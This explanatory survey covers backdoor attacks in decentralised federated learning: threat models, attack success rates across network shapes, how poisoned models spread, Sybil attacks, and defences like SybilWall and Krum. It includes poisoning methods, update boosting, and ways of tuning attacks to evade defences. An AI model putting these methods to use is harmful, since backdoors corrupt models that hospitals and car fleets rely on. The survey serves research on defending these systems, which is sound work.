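# Threat models for backdoor attacks in decentralised federated learning: what attackers know of the network and of each other

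## Decentralised federated learning, backdoors and what a threat model states

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. Hospitals can use it to train a diagnostic model without pooling patient records, and cars can use it to train a model that recognises road signs without uploading their video. Usually, a central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result. The server combines these results into a new global model, which it sends out for the next round. The most common method is FedAvg, which averages the clients' models, according to the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*.

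The clients' datasets usually differ in the labels they hold, in what their inputs look like, or in size. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children, another mostly the elderly, and a third may have ten times as many records as either. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

Decentralised federated learning has no server. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for doing without one: a server is a single point of failure, it becomes a bottleneck as the number of clients grows, and everyone has to trust it. Each client instead exchanges models directly with a limited set of other clients, its neighbours. The communication graph records which clients exchange models with each other, not the routes their network packets take, which can be quite different. There is also no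 single global model, because each client finishes training with its own.

### One round of training

Take client $i$ in round $t$. It holds a model $w_{i,t}$, which is a long list of numbers, and a private dataset $D_i$. First it trains on $D_i$ and obtains an intermediate model $w_{i,t+1/2}$, where the half marks a model that has trained but not yet mixed with others. Then it sends this model to every neighbour and receives theirs. Finally it aggregates. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, write the last step as

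$$w_{i,t+1} = \alpha\, w_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\big(\{w_{j,t+\frac{1}{2}} : j \in N_i\}\big)$$

$N_i$ is the set of client $i$'s neighbours, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the client gives its own model. AGG is the rule for aggregating the neighbours' models, such as a plain average, a median for each number in the list, or a filter that removes models that look suspicious. The formula comes from Fang and colleagues, and both groups set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

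Other protocols mix models differently, which changes how much influence an attacker has. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) examines a protocol in which a client takes a plain average of its own model and all its neighbours' models. With ten neighbours, each neighbour's model gets a weight of 1/11, or about 9%. Under the formula above, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a plain average for AGG, each gets 5%. The same attack by a single malicious neighbour therefore has nearly twice the direct influence in the protocol that paper examines.

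### The shapes of networks

Studies of these attacks rarely use real networks. They generate graphs from a handful of standard recipes.

| Graph | Who is linked to whom | Everyday picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Each client has two neighbours, in a closed circle | Guests round a table who talk only to the left and the right |
| Regular | All clients have the same number of neighbours | A club whose members each keep exactly ten phone numbers |
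| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | Chance decides separately for each pair | Strangers at a party who toss a coin on whether to swap numbers |
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | Mostly close neighbours, with a few long shortcuts | A village where some people have a cousin overseas |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | A few hubs have very many links, most clients have few | An airline map |
| Complete | Everyone has a link to everyone | A group chat |

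Names such as "random" and "scale-free" don't specify how dense a graph is. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) compared graphs of 60 clients with 166 links (random), 360 (small-world), 576 (scale-free) and 1,770 (complete). The scale-free graph had hubs, but it also had more than three times as many links as the random graph, so if a backdoor does better on it, either property could explain the difference.

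### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained model. The model answers normally unless an input contains the trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. In image recognition the classic trigger is a small patch of pixels in a corner, but a trigger can also be something ordinary. In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) used a cough to attack a model that recognises spoken commands. The backdoored model classifies other words as "stop" when the recording contains a cough.

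The attacker has two aims, which Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, state as two conditions. On clean inputs the model should give the right label with probability close to 1, and on inputs with the trigger it should give the target label with probability close to 1. A malicious client can train for both at once. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, give it an objective with one term for each aim, in essence

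$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{x \in S_{\mathrm{poi}}} P[f_w(R(x)) = y^*] \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \in S_{\mathrm{cln}}} P[f_w(x) = y]$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, $R(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added, $y^*$ is the target class, and $S_{\mathrm{poi}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{cln}}$ are the client's poisoned and clean examples.

Syros and colleagues think the two aims conflict, because a stronger backdoor tends to lower accuracy and a drop in accuracy exposes the attacker. But the drop can be tiny. With 30% of clients malicious, Feng and Stiller's cough triggers worked on 51.2% of the recordings they tested, averaged over nine aggregation rules. Accuracy on clean speech was 96.26%, compared with 96.35% without an attack, a difference too small for anyone monitoring accuracy to notice.

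An attacker can insert a backdoor through data poisoning, which changes the examples that its clients train on, or model poisoning, which tampers with the model that a client sends out. Bouchiha and colleagues use data poisoning, stamping the trigger on a quarter of the examples and relabelling those as the target class. Syros and colleagues combine the two methods by having malicious clients train on triggered images and then multiply the resulting update by a boosting factor, so that it counts for more in the neighbours' averages.

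Both techniques can also be used to make the model bad at everything. For example, a client can poison its training data without a trigger by swapping labels at random. Syros and colleagues call these availability attacks, and Fang and colleagues call them untargeted. They show up in ordinary accuracy figures, whereas backdoors are designed not to. Much of the defence literature developed in response to untargeted attacks, under the name of Byzantine robustness (a Byzantine client is one that departs from the protocol), and the two problems still get mixed up. Biswas and colleagues point out that BaDFL, which its developers present as a backdoor defence for decentralised learning, covers only an untargeted attack.

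The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR). Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, define it as the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs that do not belong to that class anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P[\,f_w(R(x)) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\,]$$

The restriction matters. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly clean model that ignores the trigger would otherwise score 10%.

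In a decentralised system each client has its own model and therefore its own attack success rate (ASR), so a single figure for the network depends on how the clients' values are combined. Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest value among the honest clients, Feng and Stiller the average over honest clients, and Syros and colleagues the average over all participants. The choice can make a large difference. In a 16-client example from Biswas and colleagues, with one attacker, the average over honest clients passed 60%, while the average over the attacker's direct neighbours ended above 80%. A worst-case figure and an average are not directly comparable, even when both papers label them "ASR".

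Uneven data can also raise or lower ASR. Researchers usually simulate non-IID data with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each client a random share of each class; the smaller its parameter, the more uneven the shares. With the parameter at 0.1, which makes the shares very uneven, Feng and Stiller saw ASR fall from 51.2% to 11.3%. Clean accuracy dropped to 64.7% in the same runs, so the models were learning both the main task and the backdoor poorly. With a milder 0.5, Bouchiha and colleagues saw the ASR of the strongest of their three attacks rise from 57% to 74%, averaged over 13 defences and two image datasets. They attribute part of the rise to defences that are designed on the assumption that honest models resemble one another, which is no longer true when the clients' data differs.

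### What a threat model states

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a result holds. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. For a backdoor in a decentralised network these headings need splitting further, because "knowledge" can mean knowledge of the network or of the models, and because a client's position becomes something an attacker may or may not get to choose. A complete threat model would settle seven points:

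- the goal: which answer the attacker wants on which inputs, and how much clean accuracy it can afford to lose;
- control: how many clients it holds, and whether it can change only their data or also their training and the models they send;
- knowledge of the graph: all of it, a part, or only the neighbours of its own clients;
- knowledge of models and rules: other clients' data, their aggregation rule, the value of $\alpha$, any defence in use;
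- placement: whether it picks the positions of its clients or has to take what it gets;
- cooperation: whether its clients know of each other, and whether they only share a plan or also keep in touch during training;
- what is out of reach, which usually means the honest clients, the rules they run and the graph itself.

Few papers settle all seven. Feng and Stiller state what their attacker controls and what it cannot touch, but not what it knows of the graph. The assumptions that papers do state can differ widely. Bouchiha and colleagues took the update formula and the value of $\alpha$ from Fang and colleagues, but not the attacker. The attacker in Fang and colleagues is a deliberate worst case that knows the whole graph, the clients' training data and everyone's aggregation rule. The one in *BackDFL* starts with no knowledge of the graph and sees only what reaches its own clients. Biswas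 and colleagues assume something in between, with malicious clients that know the graph and one another but have no access to honest clients' data.

Headline numbers don't show any of this. Suppose a network has 20 clients. Three of them are hubs, A, B and C, which are all linked to one another. The other 17 form a ring, and each also links to one hub. Going round the ring, the first six link to A, the next six to B and the last five to C. An ordinary client then has three neighbours and hub A has eight. Every client uses the formula above with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a plain average.

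In the first paper, the attacker cannot choose its positions. It ends up with three ordinary clients side by side in the middle of A's stretch of the ring. The only honest clients with a malicious neighbour are A and the two clients next to the ends of this row. Malicious models make up one sixth of the new model at each of those two clients, because half the weight goes to neighbours and one neighbour in three is malicious. At A, they make up three sixteenths. The other 14 honest clients receive no models directly from the attacker.

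The attacker in the second paper has a map of the network and takes control of the three hubs, so all 17 honest clients have a malicious neighbour and the attacker contributes a sixth of each new model in every round. Its three clients may also exchange messages outside the training protocol, whereas those of the first attacker may not know that they are on the same side. Both papers will correctly report "15% malicious clients" despite these differences.

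Published studies differ in where they place attackers in the network. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reviews seven earlier works on malicious clients. Some placed the attackers at random or ad hoc, some chose well-connected clients, and one used the last clients in the numbering. The number of malicious clients is also an incomplete measure of an attacker's resources. Lian and colleagues propose reporting an attacker's budget, which includes the number of malicious clients, the number of malicious updates that enter aggregation, the poisoned examples behind those updates and the total weight the updates receive.

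Adding a server to the 20-client network removes most of the difference between the two attackers. If all clients take part in each round and the server takes a plain average, three malicious models out of 20 make up 15% of the global model, whichever three clients they come from, and every honest client downloads that same model. Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that a server places each client one step from every other, so a poisoned update that gets past the server reaches the entire network in a single round, regardless of the attacker's position. The same is true of a complete graph. Pasquini and colleagues note that FedAvg, when every client takes part and trains on one batch of data per round, is equivalent to decentralised training in which every client is linked to every other. With a server, the attack still depends on how many malicious clients there are, what they know about the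 aggregation rule, whether they coordinate, and, if the server samples clients each round, how often it picks theirs. Knowing how the network is connected doesn't help them. Without a server, a poisoned model reaches most honest clients only through other honest clients, and it weakens each time one of them averages it with other models.

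## How a backdoor spreads from neighbour to neighbour

When clients combine models by weighted averaging, the weights determine how much a poisoned model weakens as it spreads through the network. Client $i$ gives weight $w_{ij}$ to client $j$'s model and $w_{ii}$ to its own, and $w_{ij}$ is 0 if $i$ and $j$ are not neighbours. The weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per client, and each row adds up to 1.

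Now pick any one of the numbers that make up a model, and list the value each client has for it in a column $x_t$. If the clients only averaged and did no training, then

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_t = W^t x_0$$

The entry of $W^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the share of client $i$'s model after $t$ rounds that comes from client $k$'s original model. Two rounds are enough to see why:

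$$(W^2)_{ik} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

In the first round client $k$'s model enters client $j$'s with weight $w_{jk}$, and in the second round client $j$'s model enters client $i$'s with weight $w_{ij}$. The sum covers every possible intermediate client $j$, including $i$ and $k$ themselves, because clients keep part of their own model. Over $t$ rounds, the sum covers every route of $t$ steps. Gabrielli and Tolomei describe the entry as the mixing weight that flows from $k$ to $i$ over exactly $t$ steps.

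This only works for averages with fixed weights. If a client takes a median or drops models that look suspicious, the weights depend on the models it receives and change from round to round. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore analyse plain averaging mathematically and test other rules by experiment.

### A chain of five clients

Pasquini and colleagues illustrate the weakening with five clients in a line, $u_1$ to $u_5$, each of which averages its own model equally with those of its neighbours. The clients in the middle average three models and the two at the ends average two, so

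$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

An update from $u_5$ takes four rounds to reach $u_1$. Clients $u_4$, $u_3$ and $u_2$ each give it a third of the weight and $u_1$ gives it half, so it arrives at $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{1}{54}$ of its original strength, just under 2%. An update from $u_2$ arrives after one round at half strength. Pasquini and colleagues also ran $u_1$'s model on every client's training data and found that its error grew with the client's distance from $u_1$, so it had learned least from the furthest clients.

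The exact figure depends on the protocol. With the formula Bouchiha and colleagues use, and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the same update arrives at 1/128 of its strength. Gabrielli and Tolomei weight each link by 1 divided by one more than the larger of the two clients' neighbour counts, so the update arrives at 1/81 of its strength.

$u_5$'s share of $u_1$'s model rises above 1/54 after the first arrival, because more of $u_5$'s original model gets through by slower routes, on which some client held it for a round or more. After ten rounds the share is about 10.5%, and it keeps rising towards 2/13, or 15.4%, where 2 is the number of models $u_5$ averages and 13 is the total for all five clients. Under Gabrielli and Tolomei's weights, every entry of $W^t$ approaches $1/n$ in a connected network of $n$ clients, so here each client's original model would eventually make up a fifth of every client's model.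 Averaging spreads a poisoned update without removing it, so if nothing else acted on the models, distance would affect only how long a backdoor takes to arrive.

### An attacker that injects in every round

Attackers usually send poisoned models round after round. Gabrielli and Tolomei model this as a push of fixed size $a$ in a fixed direction, which each malicious client adds to its model every round. If $\mathbf{1}_B$ is a column with a 1 for each malicious client and a 0 for everyone else, then the displacement of the clients' models after $T$ rounds is

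$$a \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t\, \mathbf{1}_B$$

In the long run, each malicious client adds about $a/n$ per round to every model in the network. Distant clients start later but then fall no further behind. The sum grows without limit, which can't be right for a real model because the honest clients keep training on clean data. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, argue that this training weakens a backdoor. The trigger has nothing to do with the main task, so ordinary training gradually overwrites the weights that carry it as if they were noise.

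A simplified illustration shows what difference this makes. Take a very long chain with an attacker at one end. Let a client's level be the strength of the backdoor in its model, on a scale where the attacker's own model is at 1. The attacker stays at 1 because it ignores the models it receives, which Biswas and colleagues also allow their malicious clients to do. In each round every honest client averages equally with itself and its two neighbours, and then its training removes 10% of the result. The levels stop changing when

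$$x_i = 0.9 \cdot \frac{x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1}}{3}$$

Suppose the level falls by the same factor $r$ with each hop, so that $x_i = r^i$. Substituting gives $0.3r^2 - 0.7r + 0.3 = 0$, and the solution below 1 is $r \approx 0.57$. The first honest client settles at 57% of the attacker's level, the second at 32%, the third at 18% and the fifth at about 6%. With no removal, the only solution that stays bounded is $r = 1$, and every client ends at the attacker's level.

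| Removed by honest training each round | Level falls per hop to | Final level one hop away | Final level five hops away |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 of the previous client's | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.84 | 84% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 57% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.34 | 34% | 0.5% |

If honest training removes the backdoor, nodes further from the attacker end up less affected by it. Otherwise, distance only slows its spread. How quickly training removes the backdoor depends partly on the attack. Neurotoxin, for instance, puts it in weights that honest clients rarely update, so their training overwrites it slowly. By this reasoning, such an attack should spread further through the network.

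If a distant client's model is clean at the end of a short experiment, the client may be permanently safe, or the backdoor may not have reached it yet. When nothing removes the backdoor, it takes about 330 rounds to get halfway to its final level in a client ten hops from the attacker, and four times as long in a client twenty hops away. After 20 rounds, it is still below a fifth of its final level even in a client five hops away. Feng and Stiller trained for only 20 rounds, and Pan and Tang for 15.

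Pan and Tang have a general version of this model for any graph, which they compare to the spread of an epidemic. Each client has a level $s_i$, and

$$s(t+1) = (I - \Lambda)\, W\, s(t) + u$$

$W$ mixes the levels, $\Lambda$ contains each client's removal rate (zero for malicious clients), and $u$ is what the attackers inject in each round. With $A = (I-\Lambda)W$, the steady state is $s^* = (I - A)^{-1}u$, which equals the series $u + Au + A^2u + \dots$. The terms are the injection itself, what is left of it after one round of mixing and removal, what is left after two, and so on. The paper also gives an upper bound that is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ at each hop, where $\lambda$ is the removal rate. At 10% removal this factor is 0.9, much weaker than the 0.57 in the chain, because the bound leaves out the dilution by honest neighbours.

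To test the model, Pan and Tang computed a predicted level for each client in a 20-client network, assuming a removal rate of 30%, and compared the clients' ranking by predicted level with their ranking by measured ASR. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, was 0.49 on medical text and 0.68 on traffic-sign images. Leaving ties aside, this means the model ordered about 75% and 84% of client pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A client's position therefore explains a good part of whether it gets the backdoor, but far from all of it.

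A client's level is also different from its ASR. When Pan and Tang scaled up the malicious updates, ASR rose smoothly in the text model, but in the image model a slight increase in scale raised it sharply. Two clients at levels of 30% and 40% might therefore respond to the trigger almost identically, or the trigger might work on only one of them.

Gabrielli and Tolomei provide the clearest evidence that a backdoor fades with distance. They planted one from a single client on a ring and measured the final attack success rate (ASR) at every honest client on the ring. The backdoor survived only for some hops from its source.

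### Why the ring looks worst in one study and safest in another

Studies disagree on whether a ring network helps to stop a backdoor. In principle it should, because each client has only two neighbours and most clients are many hops from any given attacker. Liu and colleagues say that it does, and Feng and Stiller's results support this, but Bouchiha and colleagues found the opposite.

| | Bouchiha and colleagues | Feng and Stiller |
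|---|---|---|
| Ring | 97.8% | 15.2% |
| Random graph, 4 neighbours on average | – | 43.5% |
| Random graph, 6 neighbours on average | – | 55.3% |
| Random, small-world and scale-free graphs | about 88–95% | – |
| Regular graph, 50 clients with 10 neighbours each | 65.3% | – |
| Complete graph | – | 51.2% |
| **What the figure is** | peak ASR of the worst-hit honest client | average ASR of the honest clients |
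| **Aggregation** | no defence | average over nine rules |
| **Malicious clients** | 15% | 30% |
| **Task** | recognising activities from phone sensors | recognising spoken commands |
| **Attack** | Neurotoxin | cough trigger |

The first difference to look at is whether the ASR is a worst case or an average. On a ring with $\alpha$ at 0.5, each malicious neighbour contributes a quarter of a client's new model, so a client with one on each side takes half of its new model from them. On the regular graph with ten neighbours, each malicious neighbour contributes only 5%. A worst-case ASR on the ring reflects the clients right next to the attacker, while an average also includes all those further round.

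The simplified model from the long chain shows that this alone can reverse a ranking. Put one attacker and 19 honest clients on a ring, then on a complete graph, again with equal weights and 10% removal:

| Final level of the backdoor | Ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit honest client | 57% | 31% |
| Average over honest clients | 14% | 31% |

The ring is more dangerous than the complete graph when judged by the worst-hit client, but safer when judged by the average across clients. On the complete graph the two measures give the same result, because every honest client is equally close to the attacker. Someone who runs a single hospital's model needs to know the result for the worst-hit client, whereas an attacker who wants to reach as many cars as possible cares about the average.

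This makes the two ring results compatible, but it doesn't prove that the choice of measure caused the gap, because the attacks and tasks could matter just as much. On the same speech task, with a complete graph, Feng and Stiller's own attack averaged 51.2%, while each of the five other attacks they tried averaged below 2%. Changing the attack made a bigger difference there than any change of graph.

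The average ASR of 51.2% on the complete graph mostly reflects how many of the nine aggregation rules the attack got past. The ASR was between 85% and 96% under five rules, including 95.4% under plain averaging, and below 2% under the other four. The average on the random graph with six neighbours was 4.1 points higher, and a change of 37 points under a single rule would be enough to produce that difference. Feng and Stiller suggest that a complete graph mixes malicious models with a larger number of honest ones, which is plausible, but the averages can't confirm it. The 15.2% on their ring is also not directly comparable with the 97.8% that Bouchiha and colleagues measured without a defence.

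On a ring, the average backdoor level among honest clients can depend heavily on where the attackers are. Feng and Stiller's networks have ten clients, three of them malicious. In the simplified model, three adjacent attackers on a ring of ten bring the honest clients to an average level of 36%. Spacing the attackers as evenly as possible raises the average to 71%, nearly the same as the 73% on a complete graph. This is because a ring protects clients that are far from an attacker, and no honest client is far from one when the attackers are evenly spaced.

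A matched test would change only the graph and keep the task, data, attack, aggregation rule, and numbers of honest and malicious clients the same. The graphs would also need equal numbers of links to separate the effect of their shape from that of their density. The test would draw the attackers' positions many times, or choose them by the same stated rule on every graph, and run until ASR stopped rising. Most importantly, its results would include each honest client's ASR and distance from the nearest attacker. Readers could then calculate the worst case and the average, and see whether a low average means a weak backdoor everywhere or a strong one in a few places.

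Pan and Tang come closer to this. They ran the same attacks on a scale-free graph and a random regular graph, each with 20 clients, at three shares of malicious clients and on two tasks. Under plain averaging, ASR was 13 to 24 points higher on the regular graph in all six comparisons. With 10% of clients malicious, the text attack reached 61.0% on the regular graph and 39.3% on the scale-free one. They attribute this to the regular graph's better connections and shorter paths. However, each figure is an average of only three runs, and some of them vary a great deal. On traffic signs with 30% malicious clients, the gap is 13 points, but the standard deviation on the regular graph is 22. Density could also explain part of the gap, as with the graphs that Syros and colleagues ranked.

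### More attackers, more clients

Feng and Stiller also varied the share of malicious clients on a complete graph of ten, where distance plays no part. These are again averages over the nine rules:

| Malicious clients | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.1% | 51.2% | 81.6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on clean speech stayed between 95.9% and 96.3% throughout. In the simplified model, the backdoor level on a complete graph rises from 47% with one attacker to 73% with three and 86% with seven. The measured rise is much steeper, which suggests that the backdoor has to pass some threshold before the models respond to the trigger, or before it gets past the stricter rules. One malicious client in ten is not necessarily harmless, since the lone attacker in the 16-client example from Biswas and colleagues did far more damage, though on a different task and with a different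 attack.

The aggregation rules also account for some of this, and an attacker who adapts to one rule can do worse under the other rules. Krum rejects models that lie far from the others, and the cough attack's ASR under it was only 0.46%. Feng and Stiller then had the malicious clients shrink any update that was more than 1.25 times the size of an ordinary clean one. ASR rose to 34.1% under Krum but fell to 0.7% or less under each of the other eight rules, and the average dropped from 51.2% to 4.1%. Krum isn't reliable even against the unadjusted attack, which reached 78.6% under it on a task that involved classifying the titles of Reddit posts.

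ASR on the speech task fell as the network grew, which averaging doesn't explain. With 30% of clients malicious and every client linked to every other, ASR was 51.2% with ten clients, 33.7% with 20 and 6.0% with 50. With equal weights, the malicious share of each new model in such a network is 30% whatever the number of clients, so the simplified model predicts no change.

Feng and Stiller think that clients' models drift further apart in larger networks, which may hinder malicious updates, particularly when the models are large. Their results on another task fit this explanation. With a much smaller model that detects malware from device behaviour, ASR rose from 25.7% with ten clients to 30.1% with 50.

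Another possible reason is that the larger networks had not finished learning. Accuracy on clean speech also fell, from 96.3% with ten clients to 92.0% with 50, while the number of rounds stayed at 20. In the ten-client network under plain averaging, the attack success rate was 3.7% after five rounds, 31.4% after ten, 81.6% after 15 and 95.4% after 20, so a delay of ten rounds would cut the final figure by two thirds. Longer runs with 50 clients would show whether the extra clients prevent the backdoor or only delay it.

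## What the attacker controls and how many clients it holds

An attacker's strength depends on how many clients it has and what each can do. Most studies give it full control of its own clients, from their data to the models they send, but of nothing else, though the details differ.

Syros and colleagues give the attacker the most control. It can add, alter or delete training examples, train for longer, change the learning rate or use a different objective, as long as its update has as many entries as everyone else's. The attacker can also use network failures that cause missed updates. Bouchiha and colleagues let the attacker poison examples and alter updates, but not change the graph, although an honest client may drop out for a while because its connection is unstable. Their attacker also knows the aggregation rule and settings of the clients it has compromised, so if every client runs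 the same defence, compromising one is enough to learn how all the others aggregate.

Feng and Stiller let the attacker control training and submitted models at malicious clients, "but not benign nodes, the graph, or aggregation rules". Their main attack doesn't use the control over submitted models, since malicious clients send the trained model unchanged, as honest clients do. It does require control of training, because it adds terms to the training objective. An attacker who could only add bad recordings to a client's dataset couldn't run it.

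These three threat models do not specify whether a malicious client can send different models to different neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, rule this out by assuming the protocol makes every client send the same model to all its neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues allow it, so their attacker can tailor a model to each victim.

### Three ways to get clients

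An attacker can take over clients that already take part, join as a real participant, or invent identities.

An attacker that takes over existing clients has to break into each one separately, which limits how many it can hold, unless the clients share a weakness such as the same flaw in every car's software. It inherits each client's data and links, so its position in the network depends on which clients it breaks into. Each takeover also removes an honest client. Taking over three clients in a network of 20 leaves 17 honest clients and a malicious share of 15%, whereas adding three malicious clients would bring the network to 23 clients and the share to 13%.

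The second route needs no break-in, because the attacker is already an authorised user. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) model this case in *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning*. Their attack lowers accuracy and plants no backdoor, but a backdoor attacker could get in the same way. Encryption doesn't help, because the malicious user legitimately receives its neighbours' models and can decrypt them. The admission process limits how many clients the attacker holds. A malicious hospital, for example, can join a consortium only once. The attacker's position in the network depends on who decides which clients become neighbours.

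Sybils are fake clients created by a single attacker. In an open network they take almost no effort to create, so their number has no natural limit. Linking them to honest clients is harder, because a new Sybil starts without links. Sybils linked only to each other don't affect anyone else, so their influence depends on how many links they have to honest clients. Werthenbach and Pouwelse call these links attack edges.

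Syros and colleagues mention both takeovers and Sybils, and cite Sybil attacks on streaming and file-sharing networks as evidence that the threat is real. But in their experiments they pick the malicious clients from the 60 already in the graph, often choosing the best-connected ones. This fits a takeover much better, because a Sybil would have to get many honest clients to link to it before it could become a hub.

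### Defending against unlimited fake clients

Werthenbach and Pouwelse let the attacker create as many Sybils as it likes and link them to any honest clients. But they assume that each client has a maximum number of neighbours (eight in the experiments), that every client has at least one honest neighbour, and that extra Sybils bring no extra computing power. Without extra computing power, the attacker can't train a separate model for each Sybil, and the Sybils' models closely resemble one another.

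The attacker spreads its links as evenly and as far apart as it can. The experiments have 99 honest clients, and the strongest attack gives each of them an average of four links to Sybils, or 396 in all. At eight links per Sybil, this requires at least 50 Sybils, about a third of the enlarged network. If the limit of eight neighbours includes Sybils, they make up at least half of an honest client's neighbours on average.

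Their defence, SybilWall, builds on a server-based method called FoolsGold and looks for clients that are too similar. Each client keeps a running total of the models it has trained, signs this history and sends it to its neighbours. A client compares the histories it receives and gives little or no weight to neighbours whose histories are nearly identical. This fails when a client has only one Sybil neighbour, since it has no other Sybil's history to compare. Clients therefore also pass on signed histories of other clients, mostly those nearby, so an honest client may find that its neighbour's history is suspiciously similar to that of a client two hops away.

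Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that, with four Sybil links per honest client, SybilWall and FoolsGold resisted the backdoor but most of the other rules they tested did not. They then varied the average number of links from 0.1 to 2. Under SybilWall, the backdoor did worse as the number rose, because each additional Sybil gives honest clients another copy to compare. The hard case is therefore a lone attacker, which they acknowledge SybilWall doesn't stop. Even with one Sybil link per honest client, the backdoor's success rate kept rising slowly during runs of 1,450 rounds. They suggest that clients stop training once accuracy levels off, but this only helps if the backdoor is still weak by then.

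An attacker can undermine defences that detect Sybils by their similarity if it makes its Sybils look different from each other. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest renting enough computing power to train each Sybil separately, or adding random noise to weights that hardly matter. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests FoolsGold against Sybils that degrade a medical model. Against identical Sybils, the model kept an AUC of 0.888 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) even when they made up 60% of the clients. An adaptive attack reversed this result. With another defence, which relies on the median size of the updates, the AUC fell to 0.435 at the same share because the median update came from a Sybil.

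That paper's alternative is to check identities before anyone can take part. Werthenbach and Pouwelse object that admission checks add friction and slow adoption. This is a serious drawback for an app that trains in the background on millions of phones, but hardly matters for a dozen hospitals. Checking identities makes Sybils harder to create, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a real hospital's computer.

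### Global share and local share

The default number of malicious clients is three in Syros and colleagues (5% of 60 clients), Bouchiha and colleagues (15% of 20) and Feng and Stiller (30% of 10). The percentages differ only because the networks differ in size.

These percentages are global shares, the fraction of malicious clients in the whole network. An honest client aggregates only its neighbours' models, so what reaches it directly depends on its local share, the fraction of those neighbours that are malicious. If the attacker's positions are random, the average local share is close to the global share. In a network of 20 clients where three are malicious and all have the same number of neighbours, an honest client's average local share is 3/19, or about 16%. An individual client's local share can be far from that average, especially if it has few neighbours.

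For an honest client with $d$ neighbours in this network, the probability that exactly $k$ of them are malicious is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{3}{k}\binom{16}{d-k}}{\binom{19}{d}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to draw $k$ of the three malicious clients and the remaining neighbours from the 16 other honest ones. The denominator counts all possible sets of $d$ neighbours. For a ring and for a regular graph with ten neighbours each, which is the default network in Bouchiha and colleagues, this gives:

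| Malicious neighbours | Ring: local share | Ring: honest clients | Regular: local share | Regular: honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70.2% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 28.1% | 10% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.8% | 20% | 41.8% |
| 3 | – | – | 30% | 12.4% |

On the ring, about 30% of honest clients have at least one malicious client among their two neighbours. For these clients, the malicious share of neighbours is at least half, which is too high for a rule that needs an honest majority among the neighbours. In more than a quarter of all placements, some honest client has two malicious neighbours. On the regular graph, 91% of honest clients have at least one malicious neighbour, and the average across all honest clients is 1.6 out of ten. The malicious share cannot reach half for any of them, because there are only three malicious clients in the network.

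### Limits on the total and limits per neighbourhood

Research on distributed agreement has separate names for these two ways of limiting an attacker. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call a set of malicious clients F-total if it has at most $F$ members in the whole network, and F-local if no honest client has more than $F$ of them as neighbours. Every F-total set is also F-local, but an F-local set can have far more than $F$ members. On a ring of 20 clients, for example, 18 malicious clients are 1-local if the two honest ones are next to each other, because each honest client then has only one malicious neighbour.

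Their problem is simpler than training a model. Each client holds one number, and the honest clients have to converge on a common value without leaving the range of their starting values. In every round a client discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own value. Whether this works depends on the graph. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of clients that don't overlap, at least one group contains a client with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group.

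- Against an F-local attacker, a $(2F+1)$-robust graph guarantees agreement.
- Against an F-total attacker, the exact condition is $(F+1, F+1)$-robustness. For any two such groups, either every client in one of them has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its own group, or the two groups together contain at least $F+1$ clients that do.

These conditions are for malicious clients that send all their neighbours the same value.

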